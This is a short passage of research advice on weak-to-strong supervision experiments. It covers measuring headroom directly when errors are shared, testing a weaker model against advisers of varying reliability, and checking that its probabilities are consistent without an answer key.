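Researchers should measure headroom directly instead of calculating it from the two models' accuracies, because shared errors reduce it. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. On average, the supervisors were right 79 percent of the time, and the larger models, when trained on correct answers, were right 86 percent of the time. Headroom would have been about 11 percent if the errors were independent, but the paper's averages imply only about 3 percent.

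The adviser's reliability should vary too. A model can look excellent by always copying an adviser that is right 95 percent of the time, or by stubbornly ignoring one that is usually wrong. Testing the same weaker model on the same questions with several advisers, some better than it and some worse, would expose both habits. The weaker model would need evidence of each adviser's record, since it can't be expected to adjust to a difference it can't detect.

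Without an answer key, researchers can check whether a weaker model's probabilities are consistent. Its average confidence in the stronger model's answers should be the same before and after it compares them with its own, counting both agreements and disagreements. If that average is 80 percent before the comparison and 65 percent after, the model's probabilities are inconsistent, whatever the right answers are. Passing this check doesn't establish calibration, because consistent probabilities can still be wrong. Researchers who estimate accuracy from how often the models agree should state what they assume about shared errors and report the range of accuracies possible without that assumption.
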